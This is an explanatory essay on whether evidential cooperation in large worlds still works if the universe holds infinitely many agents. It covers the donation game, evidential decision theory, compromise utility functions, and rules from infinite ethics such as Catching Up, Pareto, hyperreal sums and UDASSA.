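# Infinite ethics as an objection to evidential cooperation in large worlds

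## What is evidential cooperation in large worlds, and why does the size of the universe matter to it?

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that, in a very large universe, an agent should help realise the values of other agents, including those too distant to ever exchange signals with her. She does this by bringing about things where she lives that those agents would welcome. Her choice to help is evidence that agents who reason as she does are also choosing to help, and some of them will be bringing about what she values. Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) under the name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR).

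The argument's strength depends on the sum of benefits across a great many agents. If there are infinitely many agents, that sum may fail to rank one act above another. This problem belongs to infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes when the universe contains infinite value.

Few people work on ECL. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research organisation that published Oesterheld's paper, still keeps a list of writing on the subject, but it states in its *Overview* that ECL "is not currently one of our research priorities".

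### The donation game

The argument begins with a letter that Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and columnist for *Scientific American*, sent to twenty friends in 1983 (reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter 1985). He asked each friend to answer C for "cooperate" or D for "defect", without consulting anybody, and to aim only to get as much money as possible. If all twenty answered C, each would get $57, and if all answered D, each would get $19. But in any mixed result, the defectors would get more than the cooperators.

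Oesterheld uses a version with simpler arithmetic, the donation game, again with twenty players. A player who cooperates (C) gives $2 to each of the other nineteen, and a player who defects (D) gives $5 to herself. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. But if *m* of the others cooperate, a player gets $2*m* from C and $2*m* + $5 from D, so D is $5 better for her whatever the others do. A lone defector gets $43, the highest possible payoff, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

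Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best outcome. It recommends D, because a player's letter has no effect on the other nineteen letters and D adds $5 to whatever they bring her. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that one chooses it. A player who follows EDT compares what she should expect the others to do given that she chooses C with what she should expect given that she chooses D. Under both theories, an agent weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability, but the theories differ over how the probabilities may depend on the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT takes that dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential.

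The two theories disagree most clearly when the other nineteen players are exact copies of oneself in exactly the same circumstances. If the copies decide deterministically, they must all give the same answer, so the only possible results are twenty Cs, which pays $38, and twenty Ds, which pays $5. Hofstadter thought that ordinary rational players were in much the same position. Two schoolchildren in different counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, without influencing each other, and he held that if reason dictates an answer to his letter, every rational recipient will likewise find it. However, fourteen of his twenty friends defected.

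Real agents are seldom copies, but they can still be correlated, meaning that their choices are more likely to match because they decide in a similar way. This correlation is a matter of belief, in that learning that one such agent cooperates should raise one's confidence that another will. Suppose a player thinks each of the others is more likely to choose C, by an amount *d*, if she does. Choosing C then raises what she can expect from the others by $38*d* and costs her $5, so under EDT C is the better choice when *d* is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. The more players there are, the weaker the correlation with each of them can be. With a thousand other players instead of nineteen, *d* only has to be above a quarter of one percentage point.

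Oesterheld thinks this has few implications for dealings between people on Earth, because there are too few of them and they usually know too much about one another. If a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction tells a player that eighteen of the nineteen others will defect, her own choice gives her hardly any further evidence about them, so the argument for choosing C no longer works. He also grants that most philosophers seem to favour CDT. ECL needs EDT or another theory that counts correlations of this kind, although some defenders use an argument called the evidentialist's wager to claim that even modest confidence in such a theory is enough.

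### From twenty players to a multiverse

Agents beyond causal reach meet the conditions that people on Earth do not, because nobody has independent information about what they decide and there may be enormously many of them. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any universe or set of universes large enough to hold very many such agents, which includes a single infinite space. He also gives a practical reason to plan for such a universe. Someone who gives it only a 50 per cent chance should still, on most views of value, focus more on that possibility, because her decision matters far more if she has many counterparts.

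His example is an agent who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can reduce suffering a bit further, which is worth 1 unit to her and to others who share her aim. Or she can, for instance, found a society whose members live happily, make art and do science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who care about other things as well. Going only by her own values, she would choose the first option. A second agent, far away, cares about art and about things being interesting. Her world already has plenty of both, but it also has a lot of suffering that she could relieve with little sacrifice to her own aims. If the two think alike, the first agent's decision to be generous is evidence that the second will be generous too, and relieving that suffering is worth much more to the first agent than the unit she gave up.

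Evidential cooperation depends on similar agents adopting the same policy. They do not need to be able to repay each other, since an agent may help someone who cannot return the help and be helped by someone it could never have benefited. The agents must also care about what happens in places they will never see, because otherwise nothing done there could count as a benefit to them.

To compare the gain with the sacrifice, Oesterheld works through an idealised case. There are *n* agents whose decisions match perfectly and whose goals are independent, so that a benefit to one is neutral for the rest. Each can produce *s* units of value for herself, or *h* units for each of *k* agents picked at random from the *n*. Because their decisions match, either all the agents serve themselves or all of them help others. If they serve themselves, each gets *s*. If they help others, each of the *n* helpers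 has a *k*/*n* chance of picking any given agent, who can therefore expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *h* = *kh* units. Helping is better whenever *kh* is greater than *s*. With one beneficiary per helper and the numbers from the suffering example, an agent can expect 100 units if all help and 1 if all serve themselves. In this case, each agent should do whatever produces the most value, without giving her own values priority.

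This result does not depend on the number of agents, because a larger population has more agents who can help and, in the same proportion, more who could be helped. Size matters in a separate argument, where Oesterheld drops the assumption of perfect correlation. Perhaps 99.99 per cent of agents have never thought about such matters and do not correlate with the chooser. If a billion others do, and her cooperation raises each one's probability of cooperating by one percentage point, she can expect ten million more cooperators.

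Even if the chance of influencing any one distant agent is tiny, in a large enough universe we would almost certainly influence many of them, as long as they decide mostly independently of one another. Oesterheld uses an analogy to explain why this isn't the bad bet with a large prize that it may look like. Suppose a box holds a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any single ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly holds many blue ones. If the agents' decisions were instead perfectly correlated, a 1 per cent influence would mean a 1 per cent chance of influencing all of them and a 99 per cent chance of influencing none.

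Ten million extra cooperators are worth having only if enough of what they do serves one's own values, and the idealised case, with its fixed handful of beneficiaries per helper, does not secure that. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, supplies what is missing by sorting agents into types that share values and circumstances, so that help given to a type counts for all its members. In his model the expected value for an agent is

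(value she produces for her own type) + (*n* − 1) × (value she can expect any one other agent to produce for it).

When *n* is large, the second term is far larger than the first, so she can ignore what she achieves for herself locally. She then compares the gains when agents of other types cooperate with the losses when agents of her own type divert effort from their shared values, weighting each by the proportion of all agents she believes those agents make up.

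DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents may well correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not. If so, an agent who decides to compromise gets strong evidence of losses and only weak evidence of gains, however many agents there are. Oesterheld expects otherwise because a way of making decisions is compatible with almost any goal. For example, two agents can both follow EDT while one values art and the other values the relief of suffering. This shows that agents with different values can correlate, but not how strongly, and the case for ECL needs that correlation to be fairly strong relative to the correlation among agents who share values.

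### The compromise utility function

Actual agents do not face tidy choices between C and D. They differ in resources, opportunities and knowledge, and it is seldom obvious which act of one corresponds to which act of another. Oesterheld's solution is to have them all adopt the same goal. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent values it; the compromise utility function is a weighted sum of the cooperating agents' utility functions,

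*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

and ECL tells each of them to maximise it.

If every cooperator likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as high. A version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that, for agents who maximise expected utility, a compromise that meets this modest requirement has to be a weighted sum of their utilities, with no negative weights needed. A sum is also practical when value systems add up what happens in different places, as many do, including total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare. For these value systems, the compromise splits into one part for each place, and an agent can maximise the part within her reach without knowing what anybody else is doing. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their mean level of welfare, does not split up in this way.

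If an agent put extra weight on her own values, those who correlate with her would do the same, and all would be worse off. For example, two agents might each have the choice to keep 10 units or give the other 11. If each counts her own values double, both keep 10, when both could have had 11. Treutlein proves more generally that if the available trade-offs vary smoothly and agents maximise differently weighted sums, some other set of choices would make one of them better off and nobody worse off.

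Choosing the common weights is harder. Utility has no natural unit, so equal weights don't guarantee fairness. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 leaves her choices unchanged but makes her count a hundred times as much in the sum. One remedy is to rescale each utility function so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. Oesterheld objects that some agents would then have no reason to take part. For example, a millionaire who compromises with a beggar on these terms gives up half her resources for very little. He would rather set the weights so that everyone can expect the same gain from the compromise, though he leaves open how to measure that gain. He considers it a promising line of research to scale each function by its variance, a measure of how widely its values spread.

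Treutlein gives a counterexample to variance scaling in which two players would each get 0 without a compromise, but the scaled sum selects an outcome that gives one player 3 and the other −1. The second player has no reason to agree. Treutlein instead proposes the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement. This approach still involves weights, because any outcome that can't be improved for one agent without loss to another also maximises some weighted sum.

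### Finite sums and an infinite universe

Every step so far assumes that the number of agents is finite. The chance *k*/*n* requires a finite *n*, the compromise sum has finitely many terms, and Oesterheld's formal definition of the problem starts from "a finite set of players".

Cosmologists, however, take an infinite universe seriously. According to *Cosmology and Science Education* (2012), the consensus model strongly favours a flat, infinite space. Such a space would contain infinitely many objects if matter is spread through it as evenly as cosmologists usually assume. The theory of inflation, on which the early universe expanded extremely fast, also suggests an infinite universe. In most versions, inflation always continues somewhere, and *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* concludes that a region where it has stopped, such as ours, is infinite as measured from inside.

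Neither consideration is conclusive. Einstein's equations do not fix the overall shape of space, and *How large is our universe?* describes finite shapes that are perfectly flat. *A Note on Infinities in Eternal Inflation* (2010) offers a dissenting view of inflation, on which an inflating region grows for ever and so never reaches infinite size. Observation may be unable to settle whether the universe is infinite.

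Proponents of ECL cannot easily set aside the problems of infinite ethics, because the evidence that the universe is large enough for ECL to work is largely evidence that it is infinite. Oesterheld remarks in a footnote that most multiverse theories contain infinitely many agents. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents in his model, but he calls this assumption a problem because the most likely universe large enough to give rise to ECL is infinite.

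## How does an infinite number of agents upset the calculation?

To follow EDT, an agent needs a total value for each outcome she might expect, or at least a way to tell which total is larger. If there are infinitely many agents, she may not be able to get either by ordinary addition. Cooperation and defection may have the same infinite total, or no total at all. The weights in the compromise utility function are also in doubt, because every value system may have infinitely many holders. These difficulties come from an older problem about what a single agent can achieve in an infinite world.

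### Infinitarian paralysis

*Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) sets out this problem for theories on which the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts. These parts, called locations, may be people, experiences, lives or regions of spacetime. Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed positive amount ε, infinitely many locations have a value of at least ε and infinitely many have a value of −ε or lower. The amount must be fixed because infinitely many values can have a finite sum if they shrink fast enough, as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1. A canonically infinite world therefore contains infinite amounts of both good and bad.

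Suppose a world has infinitely many happy people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and someone's act adds ten more. If the original people each move up by ten, the newcomers can take the numbers 1 to 10. Each number still belongs to exactly one person, so by the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities, the number of happy people hasn't changed. A total calculated this way is a cardinal sum, and once it is infinite, no finite addition or subtraction changes it. So if a person can do only a finite amount of good or harm, she can't change the total good or the total bad. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. It makes all acts morally equal, including causing a holocaust and preventing one, and he thinks any theory that implies this must be rejected.

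The paralysis arises because the world is infinite, not because it is very large. If a finite universe held a hundred thousand other planets with holocausts of their own, preventing one on Earth would still save millions of lives. This would be a small share of the suffering in the universe, but the total would fall by the full amount. In a canonically infinite world, preventing the holocaust on Earth would not change the total.

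The problem remains if an agent is unsure whether the world is infinite, because even a 1 per cent chance of an infinite amount of good makes the expected amount infinite, whatever she does. This is awkward for ECL, since Oesterheld advises agents to plan for a very large universe because their decisions matter more there. By that reasoning, they should care even more about an infinite universe, where they cannot compare their options by expected value.

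### Infinitely many agents acting together

An agent who follows ECL cannot avoid paralysis by ignoring the total and counting only the good she adds. That might work for a single agent, since ten extra happy people are better than none, however many there were already. But under EDT, an agent's choice is also evidence about what all the agents correlated with her do. Bostrom considers it empirically plausible that each of us has infinitely many exact copies in an infinite cosmos, which would also contain infinitely many agents who resemble us less closely. Each of these agents makes only a finite difference, but an agent who follows ECL has to compare the sum of infinitely many such differences.

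In Oesterheld's formal definitions, a utility function assigns a real number to every combination of the players' actions. For value systems that add up what happens in different places, this number is a sum with one term for each player's part of the universe. If the sum grows without limit, there is no real number for the utility function to assign. This problem affects the value systems for which the compromise is easiest to carry out.

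Some other value systems avoid infinite totals but have less to gain from cooperation. Oesterheld gives the example of an agent who wants at least one proof or disproof of a famous mathematical conjecture to exist somewhere in the multiverse and doesn't care about any more. The value at stake is finite, but in an infinite universe somebody has almost certainly found a proof or disproof already, so the agent has little reason to seek help.

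### Equal totals

Suppose an agent and her infinitely many copies can each gain $1 by defecting or $10 by cooperating, and she cares about what all of them gain. If they defect, copy 1 gets the first dollar, copy 2 gets the second, and so on. If they cooperate, copy 1 gets the first ten dollars, copy 2 gets the next ten, and so on. In both cases there is exactly one dollar for each whole number, so the cardinal sums are the same. An agent who follows EDT and uses cardinal sums must therefore regard cooperating and defecting as equally good, even if cooperating paid each copy a million dollars.

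An agent who cared only about her own bank account could still compare $10 with $1. But ECL requires agents who care about what happens in distant places. If infinitely many agents share such an agent's values and she adds up what they all receive, the total is infinite either way.

A tie removes her reason to cooperate without giving her a reason to defect. Here the tie looks more like a flaw in the arithmetic than a fact about cooperation, since cooperating would make each copy $9 better off and nobody worse off. That reply doesn't work when cooperation makes some agents better off and others worse off.

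### Totals with no value

Suppose an agent can spend $5,000 on saving a stranger's life or on a family holiday, and infinitely many people much like her face the same choice. If she donates, this is strong evidence that they donate too. Together they save infinitely many lives and give up infinitely many holidays, so the net value is infinity minus infinity.

This expression has no definite value, because the result depends on the order of the terms. Suppose a life saved counts for +1,000 and a lost holiday for −1. Adding the terms donor by donor gives +999 each time, so the running total rises without limit. But if one adds one life, then two thousand holidays, and repeats, each round contributes −1,000 and the total falls without limit. Both orders include every life and every holiday exactly once, which is possible because there are infinitely many of each.

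Going donor by donor is surely the more natural order, but the cardinal sum does not depend on order, so preferring one order requires a further rule. Matching each sacrifice with a gain is also harder in ECL. Across an infinite universe, agents who care only about suffering make infinitely many small sacrifices and agents with other values provide infinitely many larger benefits in return, but nothing determines which benefit belongs with which sacrifice.

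Even the number of extra cooperators may be undefined. An agent could be negatively correlated with some others, who are then more likely to defect if she cooperates. Oesterheld shows that this worry is limited in a finite population. If 1 stands for cooperating and 0 for defecting, the covariance between two agents' choices, which measures how far they move together, lies between −¼ and ¼. For the average agent among *n*, the covariances with all the others can add up to as much as (*n* − 1)/4 but no less than −¼, however large *n* is, because negative correlations cannot all be strong at once. For example, if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always match.

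An infinite population removes this reassurance. If two agents in every three choose as she does and the third does the opposite, then in a large finite population her cooperation is evidence of many more cooperators overall. In an infinite population, it is evidence of infinitely many additional cooperators and infinitely many additional defectors, and the difference between the two is undefined.

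A canonically infinite world already contains an infinite amount of good and an infinite amount of bad, so its total value is undefined before anyone chooses. Bostrom notes that it stays undefined even if infinitely many similar agents act together. The dollar example gave a tie only because it left out everything bad.

### Weights without a head count

The compromise utility function needs a weight for each value system. Oesterheld says his aim of equal expected gains may need adjusting when some values are more common or have more powerful holders than others. Otherwise an agent with widespread values would have less incentive to take part, because her participation might bring those values no further gain if someone who shares them has already joined. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* also lists a value's frequency among the ways participants may differ.

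Oesterheld does not raise this difficulty, but it follows from his account of the weights. Suppose an endless line of agents all value art, except for every millionth agent, who values the relief of suffering. There are infinitely many of each, so one can pair the first art lover with the first suffering reducer, the second with the second, and so on, leaving nobody out. By a count, then, the two value systems are equally common. Suffering reducers are far rarer only by limiting frequency, the proportion approached as one looks at longer and longer stretches of the line. Unlike a count, a limiting frequency depends on the order of the agents. If the same agents lined up with the two groups alternating, each group would make up half.

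Infinite totals also undermine the methods for making the weights fair. Checking that everyone gains equally requires subtracting each agent's expected utility without the compromise from her expected utility with it, and the difference is undefined if both are infinite. The Nash bargaining solution, which Treutlein prefers, starts with the same subtraction. Rescaling each utility function to run from 0 to 1 doesn't avoid the problem because, as Oesterheld notes in a footnote, a function that takes arbitrarily high values can't be rescaled this way.

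In Treutlein's model, the test for whether an agent gains from a compromise depends on the probability that any other given agent belongs to each type, not on the number of agents. An agent in an infinite universe could therefore apply the test by simply assuming some probabilities. But if she wants them to reflect how common each type is, she must first say what it means to pick an agent at random from an infinite population. She cannot give every agent the same chance of being picked, because the chances would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were positive, whereas probabilities have to add up to 1.

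Cosmologists face a similar difficulty, which they call the measure problem. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (2026) describes it as the problem of defining probabilities when the events of interest happen infinitely often, but does not try to solve it. An agent who wants to know how common her values are in an infinite universe needs a solution, or at least a convention that other cooperators would also adopt.

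Treutlein is more worried about assuming finitely many agents than about assuming finite utilities. He finds it plausible that a solution to infinite ethics would not change his conclusions. But he thinks there is probably a continuum of agents with a continuum of value systems, as many as there are points on a line. One might be able to group them into finitely many types and approximately recover the model, though he allows that the general case could bring "qualitatively new problems". Such a grouping also leaves open how finely to divide the value systems and how much weight to give each group.

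### Oesterheld's reply

Oesterheld discusses infinite ethics in one paragraph of his appendix. He acknowledges that his calculations assume finitely many agents, each with a finite causal influence. He says an infinite universe causes "severe complications" for the kind of ethics ECL requires, which judges acts by their consequences across the multiverse. He also notes that correlated agents can together affect an infinite amount of value, which makes ECL a form of what Bostrom calls "class action". He is unsure whether this makes infinite ethics harder or is a step towards solving it.

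Infinitely many agents can make a difference to an infinite world that no single agent could make, so correlated choice might restore some of ethics' ability to guide action. But that difference is also infinite, and choosing a policy still requires comparing it with the infinite difference another policy would make. Bostrom thinks acting as a group cannot remove the paralysis without a better way of adding up value.

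Oesterheld adds that which approach to infinite ethics one prefers may well matter for many issues, including ECL, and that the institute that published his paper therefore listed infinite ethics as a promising research area. Even so, he expects a solution to preserve most conclusions of finite ethics.

Oesterheld offers no argument for this expectation, but part of it is easy to defend. People judge theories of infinite ethics largely by whether they give sensible answers in familiar cases, and they would reject one on which saving a life was no better than letting someone die. Any theory that passes this test will agree with finite ethics about a great deal. This supports ECL much less, because hardly anyone would reject a theory for failing to recommend cooperation with distant strangers. A theory could therefore preserve most of finite ethics without preserving ECL, which is consistent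 with Oesterheld's own remark that the choice of approach may matter for ECL.

The expectation is also more plausible for some difficulties than for others. Almost any acceptable theory will rank a world in which every copy gains $10 above one in which every copy gains $1. It is less clear that acceptable theories will agree on how to weigh a sacrifice in one place against a benefit in another, or on how common each value system is. Treutlein repeats the expectation, citing Oesterheld's paragraph and a later argument that relies on a particular rule for comparing infinite worlds. The paragraph contains no argument, so the expectation's support depends on that rule.

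## Can a better way of comparing infinite worlds rescue the calculation?

That rule comes from the evidentialist's wager, an argument about the same correlations between distant agents that ECL relies on. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, including Oesterheld and Treutlein, argue that an altruist who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct should usually act on EDT, even if she thinks CDT much more likely. Most of the paper assumes a finite universe, but one part deals with an infinite one and answers the objection much more fully than Oesterheld's paragraph does.

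### The wager in a finite universe

The main example is Moral Newcomb. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a highly reliable predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. The contents of box B are already fixed, so CDT recommends taking both boxes, which yields one more dose than taking box B alone, whether or not box B is full. EDT recommends taking only box B, because that choice is strong evidence that the box is full.

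If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent who takes only box B can expect to save 9.9 lives, and one who takes both can expect to save 1.1. EDT therefore favours taking only box B by 8.8 lives, while CDT favours taking both by one life. Suppose she is 1 per cent confident in EDT and 99 per cent confident in CDT. Weighted by her confidence, the advantage of taking only box B is 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives, and the advantage of taking both is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives, so she should take both.

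Other agents who face similar choices change this result. Her choice is evidence about theirs, which raises the stakes under EDT, but she can't affect what they do, so the stakes under CDT stay the same. The stakes under EDT only need to be 11.25 times as large for the result to change. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that 1,025 other agents would be enough, even if her taking only box B raised the probability that each of them does the same by only one percentage point. They consider this a modest requirement, given an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

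The argument assumes that one should hedge between decision theories, giving a theory more weight when more is at stake if it is correct. The paper defends hedging but treats it as an open question.

### Comparing regions instead of totals

An infinite universe would contain infinitely many correlated agents, but the cardinal sum of lives saved would be the same whichever choice they all made. The wager therefore requires a way to rank a world in which every copy of the agent saves ten lives above one in which every copy saves one. MacAskill and colleagues compare the two worlds one region at a time, adapting a rule that the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed in 1997.

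Let *R*₁, *R*₂, *R*₃, … be larger and larger regions of spacetime around the agent, growing without limit, and let *V*(*w*, *R*) be the value that world *w* contains in region *R*. The rule, Catching Up, is:

*w*₁ is better than *w*₂ if there is some *n* such that *V*(*w*₁, *Rₘ*) > *V*(*w*₂, *Rₘ*) for every *m* > *n*.

Ordinary addition works here because each region contains only a finite amount of value. A region with *N* copies of the agent contains 10*N* saved lives in one world and *N* in the other, so the first world is better.

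Agents who are negatively correlated with the decision-maker may outnumber positively correlated ones in some regions. The argument works only if positively correlated agents outnumber them in every region above a certain size. MacAskill and colleagues think anyone who expects positively correlated agents to be more common in a finite universe should accept this too, since an agent would need some reason to think herself unusual before expecting the opposite.

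Catching Up ranks worlds, but an agent has to choose between acts with uncertain outcomes, and for that a bare ranking isn't enough. Bostrom raises this as an objection to such rules. For example, a world where everybody has 3 units of welfare is better than one where everybody has 2, which is better than one where everybody has 0. This order alone doesn't tell an agent whether to prefer a certainty of 2 to a 70 per cent chance of 3 and a 30 per cent chance of 0. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius suggested in 2014 that she should compare the expected value of her acts in each region. If *EV*(*A*, *R*) is the expected value of act *A* in region *R*, then Expected Catching Up is:

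*A* is better than *B* if there is some *n* such that *EV*(*A*, *Rₘ*) > *EV*(*B*, *Rₘ*) for every *m* > *n*.

In a region with *N* people, the certain option has an expected value of 2*N* and the gamble 2.1*N*, so the gamble is better.

Expected Catching Up also implies that the stakes in Moral Newcomb are higher under EDT than under CDT. In a region with *N* copies of the agent, 8.8*N* lives are at stake under EDT and still only one under CDT. If she gives EDT a 1 per cent chance of being right, twelve copies are enough to justify taking only box B. If she gives it one chance in a million, she needs about 114,000. Every large enough region contains as many copies as she needs, so any confidence in EDT above zero justifies taking only box B. This conclusion is far stronger than that of the finite argument, and some readers may take it as a reason to distrust the rule.

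### The same gains and losses in different places

ECL involves losses as well as gains. Suppose an agent cares only about how well off people are. Infinitely many agents decide as she does. Some share her aim, and others care only about art. If they all cooperate, each agent who shares her aim diverts some effort to art, which leaves one person 1 unit worse off. Each art lover diverts some effort to welfare, which leaves one person 10 units better off.

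If losses and gains alternate as the region around her grows, the change in total welfare goes −1, 9, 8, 18, 17, 27 and so on. It rises without limit, so Catching Up ranks cooperation above defection. If the same people lived in different places, so that the growing region took in twenty people who lose for each one who gains, every batch of 21 people would change the total by 10 − 20 = −10, and the total would fall without limit. Catching Up would then rank cooperation below defection, although exactly the same people gain and lose the same amounts.

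This conflicts with Pareto, the principle that if two worlds contain the same people and nobody is worse off in the first, the first is at least as good, and it is better if somebody is also better off in it. Pareto implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both, wherever the people live. So the two arrangements with cooperation must be equally good, and so must the two without it. But Catching Up implies that cooperation is better in one arrangement and worse in the other, so we can't accept both Catching Up and Pareto. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that Expected Catching Up has the same problem. In their example, the people saved by anti-correlated agents all move closer to the agent than the people saved by correlated ones.

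Giving up Pareto means accepting that where people are can matter in itself. *A Stranger Priority* (Carlsmith 2022) illustrates how strange this can be with an endless line of happy planets that never interact. On a rule like Catching Up, pulling them all an inch closer together would be good enough to justify creating any finite number of miserable worlds, though nobody on the happy planets would notice.

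Pareto can also be hard to accept. In an example Carlsmith takes from the philosopher Amanda Askell, one world is an endless chain of islands where three in four people are happy, and another is a similar chain where three in four are sad. The first seems better, and comparing the worlds region by region gives the same result. Yet the same people can be distributed across the two worlds so that infinitely many are better off in the second and nobody is worse off, which makes the second better by Pareto.

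### What follows from keeping Pareto

Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues for keeping Pareto and combines it with three other assumptions. The first is that "at least as good as" is transitive, so if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The second is that people in a pair of worlds can trade positions without changing the pair's qualitative features, meaning all its features except who is who. The third is that how two worlds compare depends only on those features. She proves that, under these four assumptions, most infinite worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other.

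Her proofs work by moving people between positions, and the same method works for cooperation. Suppose that, at every integer level of welfare, infinitely many people would gain 10 from cooperation and infinitely many would lose 1. Take twelve of them whose welfare without cooperation would be 0, 1, 2, …, 11. Cooperation raises the person at 0 to 10 and lowers each of the others by 1.

Now assume that cooperation is at least as good as defection. Let each person take the next one's position, with the twelfth taking the first's. Cooperation in these new positions would give the twelve people 0, 1, 2, …, 10 and 10, while defection in the original positions would give them 0, 1, 2, …, 10 and 11. If everybody belongs to a group like this, Pareto implies that defection in the original positions is better than cooperation in the new ones. But cooperation in the new positions must still be at least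 as good as defection in the new positions, because the new pair of worlds has the same qualitative features as the old one. After twelve such moves everyone is back where they started, and the chain of comparisons implies that cooperation is better than itself, so the assumption must be false.

Each of these groups has eleven losers and one gainer. We can also sort the same infinite population into groups of ten, with nine losers and one gainer. A parallel argument then shows that defection isn't at least as good as cooperation either, so the two are incomparable in this population. Sorting a finite population in both ways would leave somebody out.

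Askell thinks that giving up any of her assumptions would be highly undesirable, but she says that accepting so much incomparability creates "highly troubling puzzles" about which acts are permissible. In response, MacAskill and colleagues claim only that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably hold a view that supports the wager. They do not settle whether one should give up Pareto to avoid it.

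### Choosing an act that is sure to turn out worse

Another objection to Expected Catching Up does not depend on moving anybody. *Infinite aggregation and risk* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a new energy source that would benefit some people for a while but cause pollution that harms everybody who comes later. With probability ½, the first person in line gains 2 units. With probability ¼, the next two people gain 2 units each instead, with probability ⅛ the next four do, and so on. The harm to each later person shrinks over time, but it falls on more and more people, so the total harm is infinite.

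Every individual has a positive expected gain. The second person, for example, has a one in two chance of losing ½ and a one in four chance of gaining 2, for an expected gain of ¼. This makes the expected value positive in every region, so Expected Catching Up recommends the energy source. But the energy source produces a finite gain and an infinite loss, however long the benefits take to arrive. Wilkinson argues that a decision theory should help people bring about better outcomes, so it should never favour an act that is certain to turn out worse.

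He proposes adding up the differences between outcomes before weighing them by their probabilities, which gives the right answer about the energy source. But changing the method has drawbacks too. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) find that a principle favouring what is better for everyone conflicts with a principle favouring what is sure to turn out better. The conflict affects many theories besides utilitarianism and expected value theory.

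The simplest form of Moral Newcomb does not have this particular problem, because a world where every copy saves ten lives is better than one where every copy saves one. The objection weakens the general rule but does not change the verdict in this case.

### Hyperreal numbers and weighted observers

Bostrom explores a different way to measure infinite worlds, using hyperreal numbers. Some hyperreals are larger than any ordinary number, but one can still add them, compare them and multiply them by probabilities. An endless sequence of ordinary numbers can represent a hyperreal, so Bostrom represents each world by the sequence of its running totals. A world with 1 unit at every location gets (1, 2, 3, …), and one with 10 gets (10, 20, 30, …), which is ten times as large. MacAskill and colleagues think this approach would support the wager too.

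Running totals still depend on the order of the locations. If they are listed so that gains and losses alternate, cooperation has infinite positive value, but if they are listed with twenty losses to each gain, it has infinite negative value. Sometimes even a fixed order doesn't settle how two worlds compare. If the values 1, −2, 1 repeat forever, the running totals go 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0 and so on. Comparing this world with an empty one requires an ultrafilter, which is a further choice about which places in the sequence count. Depending on that choice, the world is better than the empty one, worse than it or exactly as good.

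Arntzenius objects that the result also depends on how finely one divides the world. Carlsmith illustrates this with a world that contains 1 unit of value per second for ever. Counting by the second gives it the value (1, 2, 3, …), while counting in two-second intervals gives the same world (2, 4, 6, …), which is twice as much. Wilkinson adds that Bostrom's method in effect takes expected values location by location, so it would also recommend the energy source. *Evaluating the Infinite* proposes a newer way to assign hyperreal values to sums that have no finite total, and applies it to infinite worlds.

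Another approach keeps ordinary addition but counts some observers for less than others. UDASSA, which stands for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption", gives more weight to information that is simpler to produce. According to *Summary of UDASSA*, the weight is roughly ½ to the power of the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs the information. In ethics, this means an observer counts for less the longer the program needed to locate her. Ten extra bits reduce her weight about a thousandfold. The weights of infinitely many observers have a finite sum, so total welfare is also finite if there is a limit to how well or badly off anyone can be. Without such a limit, *On infinite ethics* points out, welfare could grow as fast as the weights shrink, and the total could still be infinite.

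With finite totals, the order in which one adds the gains and losses no longer matters. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose that in one language the people who gain 10 and the people who lose 1 have equal total weight, so cooperation is better. In another language, locating each of the losers might take four fewer bits. They would then have sixteen times their previous weight, and cooperation would be worse. Agents who want to cooperate would need some reason to use the same language, or at least languages that give the same result in such cases.

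Carlsmith also objects that unequal weights would justify sacrifices to move people to places that count for more. In his example, the weights are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Moving one happy person from the second place to the first would outweigh creating infinitely many suffering people from the fourth place onwards, because the move gains ½ and the suffering people have a combined weight of only ¼.

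Finite weights also keep the stakes under EDT from growing without limit, so a tiny amount of confidence in EDT may not be enough to support the wager. Similarly, MacAskill and colleagues note that discounting value by distance supports the wager only if the discount isn't too steep.

### From shared values to different ones

Even if Expected Catching Up is correct, the wager's result does not automatically carry over to ECL. In Moral Newcomb, everyone correlated with the agent is choosing how many lives to save, and she cares about saving lives. But in ECL, she has to weigh losses in places where agents share her values against gains in places where they don't.

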